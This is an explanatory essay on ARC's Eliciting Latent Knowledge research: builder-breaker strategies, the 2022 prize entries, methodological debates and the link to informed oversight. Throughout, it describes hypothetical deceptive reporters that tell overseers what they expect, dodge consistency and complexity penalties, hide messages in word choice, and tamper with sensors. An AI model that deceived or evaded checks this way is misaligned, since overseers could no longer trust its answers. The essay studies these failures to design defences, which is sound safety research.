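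The builder can respond by improving the human model. AI assistants, trained by methods such as debate or amplification, help people do experiments and learn new ideas. The better-informed operator then stages attacks that depend on the new knowledge. Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods work as well as anyone could hope, and still find a counterexample. Gradient descent changes the predictor in whatever way improves its predictions, whereas science advances by steps that people can follow, and nothing guarantees that both will produce the same knowledge with the same resources. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes. A system that could also explain to people why proteins fold as they do might take far more resources to train.

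Since a solution has to be competitive, people must stop learning when the computing budget runs out. The new bad reporter uses the best human model attainable within that budget, and it misses any tampering that depends on something outside that model. The builder could answer this counterexample by showing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar compute. Christiano and colleagues don't see how to show that. Unless someone can show it, amplification and debate can't be relied on to provide the overseer that Christiano wanted in 2019, one that knows everything the agent knows.

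The builder next proposes imitative generalization, which uses gradient descent to improve the human model directly. Training searches for the change to the human model that is predicted to help a person forecast the video best, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. An operator who adopts the selected change should know as much as gradient descent can discover within the budget.

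The best forecasting model may have no variable for a diamond or a robber. The operator would then have excellent forecasts of the video but no way to label anything else. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of the simulation we live in. People might work out which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects much faster than they could have written the code, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they saw it. But someone would still have to specify how to recognise it, which is the builder's original problem.

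After these three failures, ARC suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK. The theorem from Friedl and colleagues later supported this suspicion.

### Penalties on the reporter

The remaining five strategies each add a regularizer that is meant to favour the direct translator.

Penalising complexity favours the direct translator if the predictor is small, because the translator only has to map each human concept to where it appears in the predictor, while the human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world. But the translator gets more complex as the predictor grows and the simulator doesn't, so with a large enough predictor the penalty can favour the simulator.

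In the Game of Life example, the translator needs the exact five-cell pattern of a "D", while the human simulator needs only the rules for how a D behaves. If the objects people reason about were a million cells across, the translator would have to store enormous patterns, but the rules for how the objects behave could stay short. Training a separate reporter for each question doesn't help, because even a single concept can have an arbitrarily complicated translation.

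**Penalising computation time** might favour the direct translator, because it can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to do inference in the entire human model to answer one question. The breaker can again make the predictor huge. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the answer depends on a large fraction of them, the direct translator will be slow too.

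This counterexample is weaker than the one for complexity, because inference can be extremely hard. The human simulator may have to search through a vast number of explanations for a video, while the translator reuses a search that the predictor has already done. The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions never require hard inference. An encrypted message would be hard to decode, but it might also be too hard for the translator, and then it wouldn't help the builder. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a cleverly chosen set of questions that is hard for the human simulator and easy for the translator, and left this open for further research.

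**Late-computed variables.** The predictor computes the video last, after computing the events that produce it. A reporter that depends on the finished video is suspicious, so the builder penalizes the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads.

Suppose the predictor predicts an hour of events one minute at a time. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at minute 20, and the screen rips at minute 50. The direct translator needs only the first 20 minutes of prediction to report the theft, but the human simulator needs the first 50, because its answer depends on whether the people watching will see evidence of the theft.

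What people will believe is sometimes determined before the facts are. In the breaker's counterexample, the robber first tampers with the camera so thoroughly that nobody will notice, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it. It would then report that the diamond is safe as soon as the robber controls the camera.

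The builder proposes rewarding reporters for working with few predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and it would produce gibberish if somebody rearranged the variables. The human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. The builder estimates how many predictors a reporter works with by searching for a simpler predictor that works with the same reporter.

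A dishonest reporter can pass this test by memorising what its predictor looks like. Before each answer, it spot-checks a random part of the predictor, outputs nonsense if that part doesn't match what it memorised, and otherwise simulates a human. The reporter then works with only one predictor, but memorising that predictor makes the reporter more complicated.

A rough calculation shows when this pays. Say the human simulator takes H bits to describe, the translator T bits and the predictor P bits. The reward for being specific to one predictor is at most P. If the total penalty is complexity minus this reward, the two reporters get

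cheating reporter: (H + P) − P = H

direct translator: at least T − P

Suppose H is 1,000 and T is 100,000. If the predictor takes a billion bits, the translator's penalty could fall below 1,000, and the translator would win. If the predictor takes only 10,000 bits, the penalty is at least 90,000, and the translator loses.

The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is short to describe but enormous to run, such as a simulation of every atom from a few physical laws. But the predictor must also encode which arrangements of atoms are likely, including those that make up people, and that information isn't short to describe. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this requirement rescues the strategy, though they say the question "isn't completely settled".

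The last strategy is to check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many situations. The human simulator makes up the most convincing story for each video separately, so the stories may contradict each other.

In the report's main example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Normally the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Now suppose the vault keeps accessing a certain memory location. Because this can corrupt the camera, the predictor raises its estimate of the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see the memory access but don't think it matters.

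With the memory access, the diamond has about a 50% chance of looking safe. A person who sees it looking safe considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator assigns about 25% to each.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% or less | 6% |

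The human simulator often reports tampering and often reports a successful defence, but almost never both at once. This suggests that somebody is explaining the same picture as either one or the other, and a regularizer can penalise this pattern.

The breaker responds with a reporter that evades the check. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for suspicious patterns like the one in the table, and adjusts its answers to remove them. To adjust them in the right direction, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would be too slow, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N, and the predictor 10¹² × N, the reporter can run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than the translator.

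Christiano and colleagues call the general argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might give the honest reporter a large advantage. Such a check is appealing partly because the reporter doesn't know which other situations people will compare with this one, just as a suspect questioned alone doesn't know what another suspect will say. But the check in the example has another flaw, which is that a cheating reporter could look more consistent than an honest one by pushing its answers further in the approved direction.

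### Reasons for consistency

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about the approach of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because something inside the predictor connects the two facts, whereas the human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that people will find consistent.

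They tentatively describe a "reason" as a way to verify that the answers will be consistent. The crudest way is to run everything on many inputs and check. A better reason might be that one neuron represents the diamond at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and the two are strongly connected. Training would then produce a reporter together with a reason, and could favour reasons that are simple or that depend on the predictor rather than the reporter. Another criterion could be how much more likely the reason would be if the predictor and the human were describing the same reality and the reporter matched their descriptions correctly. A reporter that searches for consistent stories would fit people's expectations anyway, so its consistency would be poor evidence of a correct translation.

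The idea has no counterexample, mainly because it is too vague to have one. Christiano and colleagues admit that they don't have a good account of what reasons are or what to do with them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two other hopes. The first is that a regularizer might force even the best dishonest reporter to learn direct translation and use it alongside some shortcuts. Imitative generalization could then show people both parts, and they could keep the translation and discard the shortcuts. The second is to give the reporter only a few facts about a concept, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, and let it find whatever in the predictor fits them. These facts might take less space than the whole human model, but only if some simple rule excludes the human simulator from the search.

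*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes a strategy for handling a powerful AI with no time to prepare. The strategy is to train many reporters with different penalties and data, and to distrust any plan if even one of them reports tampering. Only one reporter has to notice the problem for this to work. The paper predicts that even this would fail on large enough models that do their own internal learning or planning.

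### The prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. A proposal didn't have to solve ELK, but breaking it had to require a new counterexample. ARC said this meant the proposal had to work in a case that combined all the bad features of earlier test cases. The predictor could be arbitrarily large yet short to describe, translation could be arbitrarily complicated and slow, people's beliefs could be predictable before the truth was, and there might be no experiment that could reveal the tampering afterwards. The top prize was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and found promising enough, or one that took a new idea to break.

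The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people had submitted 30 proposals by mid-January, and that 8 people won a total of $70,000. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in the contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won $50,000. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the judges acknowledged that their standards had shifted somewhat between the two halves of the contest.

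### More evidence for the human

Some proposals, including several that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid for retroactively, tried to give people a better view. Developers could install extra cameras or microphones without training the predictor on them, and show the recordings to the people who label the cases. ARC replies that the AI may be able to deduce where the extra sensors are. The human simulator could then predict their readings too, and answer as a person who had seen all the recordings would. Developers could instead ask the AI what an imaginary sensor would show. But every sensor described to the AI in training exists, so a description of one that doesn't may only indicate that something odd is going on.

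People could also run experiments afterwards to expose tampering, with an AI's help. But an AI that can design such experiments may also be able to fake evidence of tampering in an untouched room, so people would have to look for rooms where a very short experiment finds evidence of tampering. Suppose, following the Alignment Research Center, that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps can be undone in 10, so a short experiment exposes it. Tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300 to undo, but tampering with an untouched room takes only 200, so the thoroughly tampered room would look safer than the untouched one.

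A solution cannot rely on covert tampering beginning like a clumsier attempt that people can recognise. In the counterexample, an AI first installs a device that will cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code it has fixed in advance. Changing any one of those actions prevents the tampering, so there is no similar but clumsier attempt to compare with it.

Other contestants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may learn to imitate an evaluator who is only somewhat better than the last one in the series. If developers label each case with the quality of its evaluator, the model may behave badly when it gets a label that could not have appeared in training.

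*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* includes a small test of the labelled version. A language model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, and training rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, by an amount that depended on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the researchers then described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, a case absent from training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine runs showed no improvement. The result shows that a model can sometimes extrapolate to a better evaluator, but the test used a domain where people can easily describe a better evaluator and check the sums themselves.

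### Rewards for useful answers

The human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or convincingly faked, so some contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what the predictor knows. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal numbers to choose randomly among the stories that fit the video. Its answers then vary widely but reveal nothing about the diamond. ARC gave the best of these proposals honourable mentions.

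A more popular idea was to reward answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center credits sixteen people or teams with prizewinning versions. A reporter can defeat the simplest versions by hiding information in its choice of words, much like the messages hidden in Christiano's cat pictures from 2016. Contestants responded by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker then has the reporter hide information in claims that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions doesn't fully solve this, because some relevant answers can't be checked either. The video doesn't settle whether anybody has tampered with the camera, for example, so the reporter can use its answer to that question as part of the code.

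Another version gives the predictor a helper that reasons with the human model, in the hope that the predictor will get the most useful work out of the helper by describing the situation honestly. But the predictor could instead describe a room where everything depends on the result of a calculation, run by an imaginary computer in the corner, and choose whatever calculation it needs done. The helper would do the calculation, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the real room.

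Some contestants tried the reverse, penalising reporters that another model could easily adapt to predict human behaviour. The breaker responds by scrambling the human simulator's internal workings so that another model can't adapt them. If the human simulator is much simpler than the translator, it can still be simpler after scrambling.

### Limits on how the reporter works

Marks proposed, as Christiano had in 2021, that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the answers. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives almost the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". It is still difficult to define a small change. If the predictor stores its knowledge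 as sentences, adding the word "not" to one of them barely changes the predictor but greatly changes the world it describes.

Several contestants limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses what to read, it can look for the smallest part that determines what people will believe, as in the robber example above. If the designers choose in advance, an honest reporter may not find what it needs, because a predictor that keeps a running list of facts could store the same fact in a different place each time. Choosing at random fails if every selection large enough for honest translation is also large enough for human simulation.

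Abram Demski proposed changing the predictor's state just enough to change one answer, rerunning the later steps, and asking people whether the other answers still make sense. A dishonest reporter can reserve one part of the predictor as a signal. When that part changes, the reporter treats the change as an instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and answers as a human would under that assumption. Altering the signal takes a smaller change than altering the predictor's actual beliefs about the diamond, so the test would alter the signal instead.

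Three prizewinning entries proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The first predictor might be simple enough that training would favor direct translation, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that starts out honest will stay honest. The breaker supposes that at some point the predictor acquires a second, unrelated way of predicting the world, for example by tracking whole objects in the Game of Life as well as single cells. The honest reporter then needs a whole new translation at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier. The reporter could then be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

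Proposals from Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and from an anonymous contestant, "P", compress the predictor's state so that it can still be used to answer questions but no longer reveals what the camera will show. The counterexample, one of the less certain ones, is that in principle the most compact summary that answers people's questions comes from simulating a person and storing only that person's conclusions. The obvious way to compute this summary is to list every possible world, and the Alignment Research Center didn't know whether there was a feasible shortcut. It expected that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

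## Is the builder-breaker method a reliable test of progress?

The builder-breaker method is a reliable way to show that a training strategy comes with no guarantee, but a much poorer measure of how close anyone is to a strategy that has one. One convincing counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, but a strategy may survive only because the breakers ran out of ideas. Christiano accepts this limit in *My research methodology* (2021), where he writes that he doesn't expect a proof of safety. He hopes for convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure, after which people would still have to build the system and test it.

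### A substitute for experiment

Many machine learning researchers had told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical work on alignment gets too little feedback and is too loosely connected to real risks. Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns and think robust progress is very difficult without something similar to proof or experiment. They want the builder-breaker game to fill that role. A builder learns that an idea has failed when the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that would have scored just as well in training.

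Christiano and colleagues say the builder-breaker method lets them test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. They can also study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show. For example, a strategy that depends on people outsmarting an AI might work until the AI overtakes people in some important field, then quickly break down. Researchers who waited for an experiment to show the problem might have little time left to solve it.

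The method is also supposed to give clear feedback. Suppose the camera shows a diamond because the AI has put a fake on the pedestal, and the reporter says the real diamond is there. We can call that answer wrong without a theory of truth. Christiano and colleagues say they rarely get stuck on whether a counterexample "really" defeats a strategy. They also count it as a failure when they try to make an idea more precise and can't.

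It is harder to tell from a series of defeats whether the builder is getting closer to a solution. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) suggests looking at the kind of objection the breaker finds. Early in the game, a good breaker should try to rule out as many similar plans as possible with a single objection. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical flaw, the plan is probably plausible as far as it goes and needs more detail.

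By this measure, the work on ELK had made some progress by December 2021. Christiano and colleagues first thought the hard part was finding any loss that favoured the direct translator over the human simulator. Several of their penalties seemed to do this in the simplest case, and the breaker needed more elaborate reporters, such as one that spot-checks its predictor. They no longer knew whether there was one fundamental difficulty or only a collection of technical ones. But Demski adds that a breaker may rightly sense that a whole plan is doomed and still find only technical flaws. The objections could then become more technical without the plan getting closer to working.

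### Earlier versions of the method

Yudkowsky defended a related method in 2015, in Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*. The concern is that an AI may behave well until it reaches some level of ability and then behave badly. It may not have planned this beforehand, in which case even someone who could read its thoughts would get no warning, so people have to foresee such problems.

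Yudkowsky expected critics to call this approach too pessimistic, or to say it was cut off from reality and produced only bad ideas. He replied that people are far too optimistic about building safe AI, and that their optimism is on the record. The page gives no examples to support this, only a note to find three prestigious ones.

Arbital also acknowledges that many of the foreseen problems had no explicit model. For instance, nobody had described an AI at a particular level of ability that would cause a catastrophe because people understood self-referential reasoning poorly. Such a description would help show that the problem mattered and what exactly it was. ARC's breaker has to provide such a description in every round, which seems to be the biggest improvement on the 2015 version. Christiano and colleagues mention other differences. They care more about the daily process of research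 than the philosophy behind it, they accept stranger counterexamples, and they don't claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI.

Christiano's 2021 post shows how a breaker can check a failure story by adding detail. In one example, an AI predicts the world by simulating atoms. It can read its video data directly from the simulated computer, so it never learns which atoms make up a person. When he added detail, Christiano noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But when he replaced the atoms with a model that was only somewhat more detailed than the human one, or one that was simpler but alien, the same problem came back and the strategy still failed.

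### What did the written rules add?

Christiano already worked in roughly this way in 2016, when he suggested remedies in his post on informed oversight and described how they might fail. The post also had a test case (the oracle) and a bad policy (the agent that uses the oracle's shortcut). Saunders continued in the same style in 2017, finding a failure in the idea of rewarding an agent for explanations and then proposing a fix.

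ARC used these elements more systematically. The early remedies for informed oversight failed for different reasons, such as a plagiarist keeping quiet, an explainer missing a step, or an agent never encountering a penalty. In the ELK report, nearly every strategy has to deal with some version of the human simulator. When a strategy defeats one version, the breaker has to explain how the next version gets around it, so readers can see what the strategy achieved before it failed.

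The burden of proof made a larger difference. In the discussion of Saunders's rare checks, nobody could show whether an agent would respect penalties it had never received. Under ARC's rules, the doubters win because an agent that learns only from the penalties it receives is possible. That result doesn't establish which kind of agent people would actually get.

The builder-breaker method also leaves open when to give up on an idea. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised this in a comment on Christiano's post. He recalled that in about 2016 people had already doubted whether amplification could translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Christiano's later reason for looking beyond amplification seemed to be much the same objection, stated more clearly, so Shah asked what had changed.

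Christiano replied that he treats a failure story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible. He said he could probably have told such a story about amplification at any time, yet until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By the standard he later wrote down, amplification had failed from the start, but he kept working on it because he hoped to repair it. He also said there is no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. Researchers can therefore agree on every counterexample and still disagree about whether an idea is worth pursuing.

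### Judging knowledge without defining it

To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model knew its answer was wrong, but ARC has no definition of knowledge. The method also relies on facts being "unambiguous", which commenters on ARC's announcement questioned too.

Charlie Steiner worried about treating "the same diamond" as a fact about the diamond alone, when it depends partly on how people think about diamonds. An AI that searches through enough plans may find one where the details of human thinking matter. Steiner was willing to start with judgements that people are competent to make, but not to assume that people are competent everywhere until something went wrong. Ramana Kumar asked how it could be perfectly clear whether a diamond was there if no set of observations would let a person find out. For instance, if tiny robots are filtering what people see, do the possible observations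 include what people would see after switching the robots off?

ARC replied that one can describe a simple universe in which a fact is definite even though the inhabitants can never discover it. In its Game of Life example, a particular cell is either alive or dead, even if people who see only the totals for large blocks can't work out which. ARC also said that it felt much better about using its concepts to judge a particular counterexample than about trying to define them formally. It admitted that precise definitions might still help solve the problem, and that its existing counterexamples might have flaws it hadn't recognised.

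The reply works well for rejecting strategies. If a reporter answers that nothing is covering the lens even though the predictor's forecast depends on a photograph being there, the exact meaning of "know" hardly matters. The meaning would matter much more if a strategy survived all the obvious counterexamples and only doubtful ones remained. Christiano and colleagues would regard that as very promising, but without a definition of "know" they would have no agreed way to tell whether they had finished.

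### Methods that might work on real networks

In a comment on Demski's post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that the method encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another. He argued that they end up searching "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may lose touch with the real problem.

Turner's example is a network first trained on a large body of data and by imitation. Turner conjectures that it will know about training in general without modelling its own training in detail. If developers then reward it for approaching a diamond, the first updates may strengthen its existing concept of a diamond. Once that concept guides its behaviour, later training may never develop the parts of the network that would model the training process. A breaker can describe a network that learns to model its training instead, and the builder may then design a complicated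 scheme to prevent this. Turner would rather find out which training settings lead to which result.

Demski answered that a builder can make Turner's argument, and can run an experiment if the disagreement depends on something testable. Turner accepted that the complaint was about how people tend to play the game, not its ideal form. Demski still doubted that experiments on current networks would reveal much about far more capable ones.

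This defence depends on a more flexible version of the game than ARC's. Demski allows the builder to argue that a failure is improbable, whereas ARC counts any failure that could happen. There is a good reason to take unlikely failures seriously, because one may be a sign of many others. If a plan has 50 independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

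But a strict worst-case standard also gives no credit for backup arguments. Demski imagines a plan with three assumptions and three separate safety arguments, each of which relies on a different pair of assumptions. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds. If each assumption has an independent 90% chance of being true, a single argument holds with 81% probability, while at least one of the three holds with about 97% probability. An engineer would much prefer the plan with three arguments, but a worst-case breaker can defeat either plan by describing a world in which two assumptions are false.

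Christiano responds to the charge that his examples are unrealistic by arguing that powerful networks will probably do some reasoning that resembles the simple kinds he studies, along with much else. If a method fails on simple reasoning, he doubts it will work on a network that mixes simple and complex reasoning. A bigger and messier network is more likely to have a few neurons that people can understand, but people are less likely to understand the whole network.

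That is a reasonable argument against expecting complexity to help, but the size of the effect also matters. Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately crude example of a method that works on a tidy predictor with up to a billion parameters. On a realistic, messy network, it might work up to a trillion, because most of the parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world. The method would fail ARC's test in both cases, but the higher limit could make it useful for much longer.

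A strategy defeated by a counterexample may therefore still be worth using. Christiano and colleagues found no strategy that works in every case, but they think a best guess at a practical approach would use many of the ideas in their report. Christiano also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He wanted theoretical and empirical research to go on at the same time.

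### Who decides what is plausible?

A computer scientist can write out the exact graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, and anyone can check the result, but nobody can write out an entire world in which an AI deceives its owner. Christiano concedes that computer scientists therefore have better-grounded intuitions about what counts as a hard case. He thinks the difference is usually one of degree, because they rarely write out the whole graph either.

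He also compares his method with the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions. One of these, semantic security, roughly requires that an encrypted message give no practical help in working out anything about the original. The comparison gives some reason for patience, but ELK lacks such definitions, which cryptographers can now use to settle disputes that once depended on intuition.

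A builder-breaker round in the comments on ARC's announcement shows how much the method still relies on judgement. A commenter proposed comparing a person's model of the world with an AI's by what each predicts the sensors will show after any sequence of actions. ARC imagined connecting the camera and the vault's controls to a box that simulates the world as the person believes it to be. The two models' predictions would match perfectly, so the proposed comparison would treat the tampered vault as safe.

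The commenter replied that an AI whose predictions matched so closely might no longer know any difference between the two situations. Both would also earn the same reward, so training would give the AI no reason to look for the box. ARC answered that the AI must have understood the tampering to set it up, and that it would have a reason to tamper because real success gets harder as tasks become more ambitious, while faking success stays about equally hard. ARC's answers seem stronger, but it said it was "not at all confident" that proposals of this general kind must fail.

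### Why did outsiders repeat ARC's ideas?

Most entries in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest explored approaches that ARC had already considered. One commenter on the prize announcement described sending ARC some rough ideas, including one for forcing the AI to use concepts compatible with people's. ARC thought its existing counterexamples broadly covered them. The commenter posted the ideas publicly so that ARC could explain why they didn't qualify. ARC also wrote about approaches that its report had left out, based on proposals by John Maxwell and others, and offered one or two counterexamples to each.

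The repetition among entries could mean that ARC had searched the area thoroughly, or that everyone was searching where ARC had told them to look. Contestants had a long report that taught them what a strategy and a counterexample looked like, and the rules rewarded ideas that needed a new counterexample. Turner's suggestion to test experimentally what networks learn would have fitted the contest poorly, because it offers a measurement instead of a strategy that works in every case. Either explanation would lead to many repeated entries, so the repetition is weak evidence for both.

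Some people ran into the same obstacle without having read the ELK report. ARC first encountered the simulating-box counterexample in the 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues also say that an earlier discussion by Yudkowsky, "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", contains essentially the same counterexample as their human simulator. This suggests that the game didn't create the obstacle. However, these researchers had read each other's work for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. It also does little to show whether the best way past the obstacle is a strategy that wins the game.

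### What happened to ARC's forecasts?

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst case was solvable. He gave a 25% chance that, within a year, there would be major progress that qualitatively changed ARC's picture of the problem.

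Nobody solved ELK in 2022. A reviewer of the announcement still called ELK an open problem after the contest, and in 2026 Friedl and colleagues were still proving limits on what training could guarantee. ARC made more progress on explaining why the problem is hard. The contest produced more counterexamples, and ARC could list the awkward features that a solution would have to handle all at once. But Christiano and colleagues had defined major progress of this kind as finding a counterexample that cleanly captured one fundamental difficulty. A list of features that defeat different strategies doesn't meet that standard, so the first forecast came true only in part.

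The 25% forecast is harder to score because it depends on what ARC would count as a change in its view of the problem. The contest didn't produce an idea that ARC considered worth the top prize. If ARC's view didn't change, the forecast was still reasonable, since events with a 25% chance should fail to happen three times out of four.

The 50% forecast hasn't been resolved yet. The theorem from Friedl and colleagues doesn't settle it, because it doesn't cover methods that examine a network's internal computation. In 2021, Christiano was optimistic about the worst case partly because he thought people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. He also felt that deliberate deception by an AI ought to be avoidable. He argued by analogy that if opening a compressed file lets an attacker record everything you type, better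 programming should be able to prevent it, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be.

A commenter compared AI to bridges, which rarely collapse when they're finished even though most possible designs would. Another replied that the comparison only works if somebody can sketch a bridge that would stay up, which nobody could yet do for AI. The strategies that ARC defeated don't show whether a solution exists, because a similar run of failures would occur if a solution were impossible or only hard to find.

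## Are the two problems the same?

Solving ELK would solve most of the informed oversight problem that Christiano posed in 2016, but solving the 2016 problem would not solve ELK. This is mainly because the overseer in the 2016 problem is stronger than the agent, while the SmartVault's owner in ELK is weaker than the predictor.

| | Informed oversight (2016) | ELK (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody has to judge | An output, such as an essay or a picture | Answers to questions about the world |
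| Who is stronger | The overseer | The model |
| What counts as success | The agent does the best it can by the overseer's goals | The model never gives an answer it clearly knows is worse than another |
| What the overseer is missing | Facts about how the output came about | Facts about the world, perhaps in terms no person uses |
| Access to the model's internals | Allowed, preferably with few assumptions about them | Full, and a solution may add new parts |
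| Permitted cost | Not exponentially more than an ordinary system | About the same as an ordinary system |
| Central counterexample | A plagiarist who says nothing | A reporter that says what a person would believe |

Computer scientists can compare two problems by reduction, which means supposing that one is solved and trying to use that solution to solve the other. This is stricter than comparing them in a table, which can make them look more different than they are.

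### From ELK to informed oversight

Suppose somebody has solved ELK, and take the 2016 agent that writes essays. ARC's problem statement also covers agents trained by reward, so the solution supplies a reporter for this one. Before marking an essay, the overseer asks the reporter whether any of the text comes from a book, and takes the answer into account:

B(x, y, s) = E[U(x, y) | y, s]

Here x is the task, y is the essay, s is the reporter's answer, and U is what the essay is really worth to the overseer.

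In the earlier example, a polished original was worth 0.9, a polished copy 0.1 and a plain original 0.6, and the overseer had to give both polished essays the same mark. With a truthful reporter, the overseer can tell them apart and mark them 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that can only write plain originals now does better by submitting one than by copying a polished essay, and an agent that can write a polished original does best by writing one.

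The reporter doesn't have to be very reliable, as long as its mistakes are random. Suppose it misses a fraction m of copies, and the overseer gives 0.9 to every polished essay that the reporter calls original. On average, a copy then earns

0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.1 + 0.8m

This is more than 0.6 only if m is above 0.625, so the reporter could miss more than half of all copies and still deter copying. Predictable mistakes are much worse, because the agent can learn to copy in whatever way the reporter always misses.

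An ELK solution guarantees honest answers only about things the model knows. Whether the 2016 agent "knows" that it copied or hid something depends on the case. The features that Christiano and colleagues treat as signs of knowledge give different results for the two main examples.

Plagiarism fits the problem of eliciting latent knowledge fairly well. Whether a passage matches one in a book is a question about the world with two very different answers, and people know what matching passages look like. A system that writes novels probably also understands what copying is. It is harder to meet the requirement that the fact matter for the model's own task. A photograph over the lens is there whatever the predictor outputs, and the best prediction depends on it. But an essay becomes a copy only when the plagiarist writes it, so it's odd to ask what the best essay would have been if this one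 weren't copied. Asking about the book's contents solves this, because they affect the essay without depending on it, and a worse book would have produced a worse mark.

Hidden messages fit ELK less well. The 2016 agent may be far less capable than its overseer, and a network that only draws cats may have no concept of a message. ELK doesn't require a correct answer to a question the model doesn't understand. The overseer also gives a picture the same score with or without a message, so the message never lowered the agent's loss. Three of the features on the list require the knowledge to have lowered the loss. They aren't necessary conditions, and anyone who watched an agent encrypt a message would say that the agent knew about it. Still, ELK is about knowledge that a model acquired because it helped in training, and knowing about the message didn't help.

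The overseer also has to know what to ask, much as Taylor and colleagues had to know what a report should contain. Answers in ordinary language partly solve this, because the overseer can catch the plagiarist by asking a broad question, such as whether the agent really composed the essay. The vault's owner can likewise ask whether the camera shows what is in the room, even without having considered that it might show a photograph.

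A solution to ARC's narrow version of ELK might not catch the cat painter hiding a message in the last bits of a picture. People expect those bits to look like noise and have no explanation for them except chance. That answer is acceptable in the narrow version, which Christiano and colleagues say can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. People do understand encryption, so a direct question about a hidden message would have to get a true answer, but the overseer would have to think to ask it.

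### Rewarding the agent for the reporter's answers

Training is also more complicated here because the agent's reward depends on the reporter's answers. ARC's statement begins with an ordinary system and a fixed loss, then adds a reporter, but here the agent and the reporter can't be trained one after the other.

If the overseer trains the reporter only once, the reporter will soon be out of date. Training changes the agent's internals, and it favours changes that make the old reporter output "original". The overseer therefore has to keep updating the reporter as the agent changes. Christiano and colleagues expect something similar for the vault, where the predictor may need several rounds of training on increasingly sophisticated plans, and they don't think this changes the basic picture. The overhead seems manageable, because if the reporter adds 10% to each round, it adds 10% overall.

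Even a perfectly honest reporter can leave the agent with a bad incentive, because it reports only what the agent knows. Suppose two versions of the agent copy the same passage. The first works out that the passage comes from a book, so the reporter mentions the book and the essay gets 0.1. The second never works this out, so its reporter has no source to mention and the essay gets 0.9. Training on the reporter's answers therefore rewards the agent for losing track of its sources. This might count as success under the literal wording of the 2016 problem, since the second agent does the best it can with what it knows, but the overseer still ends up with a plagiarized essay.

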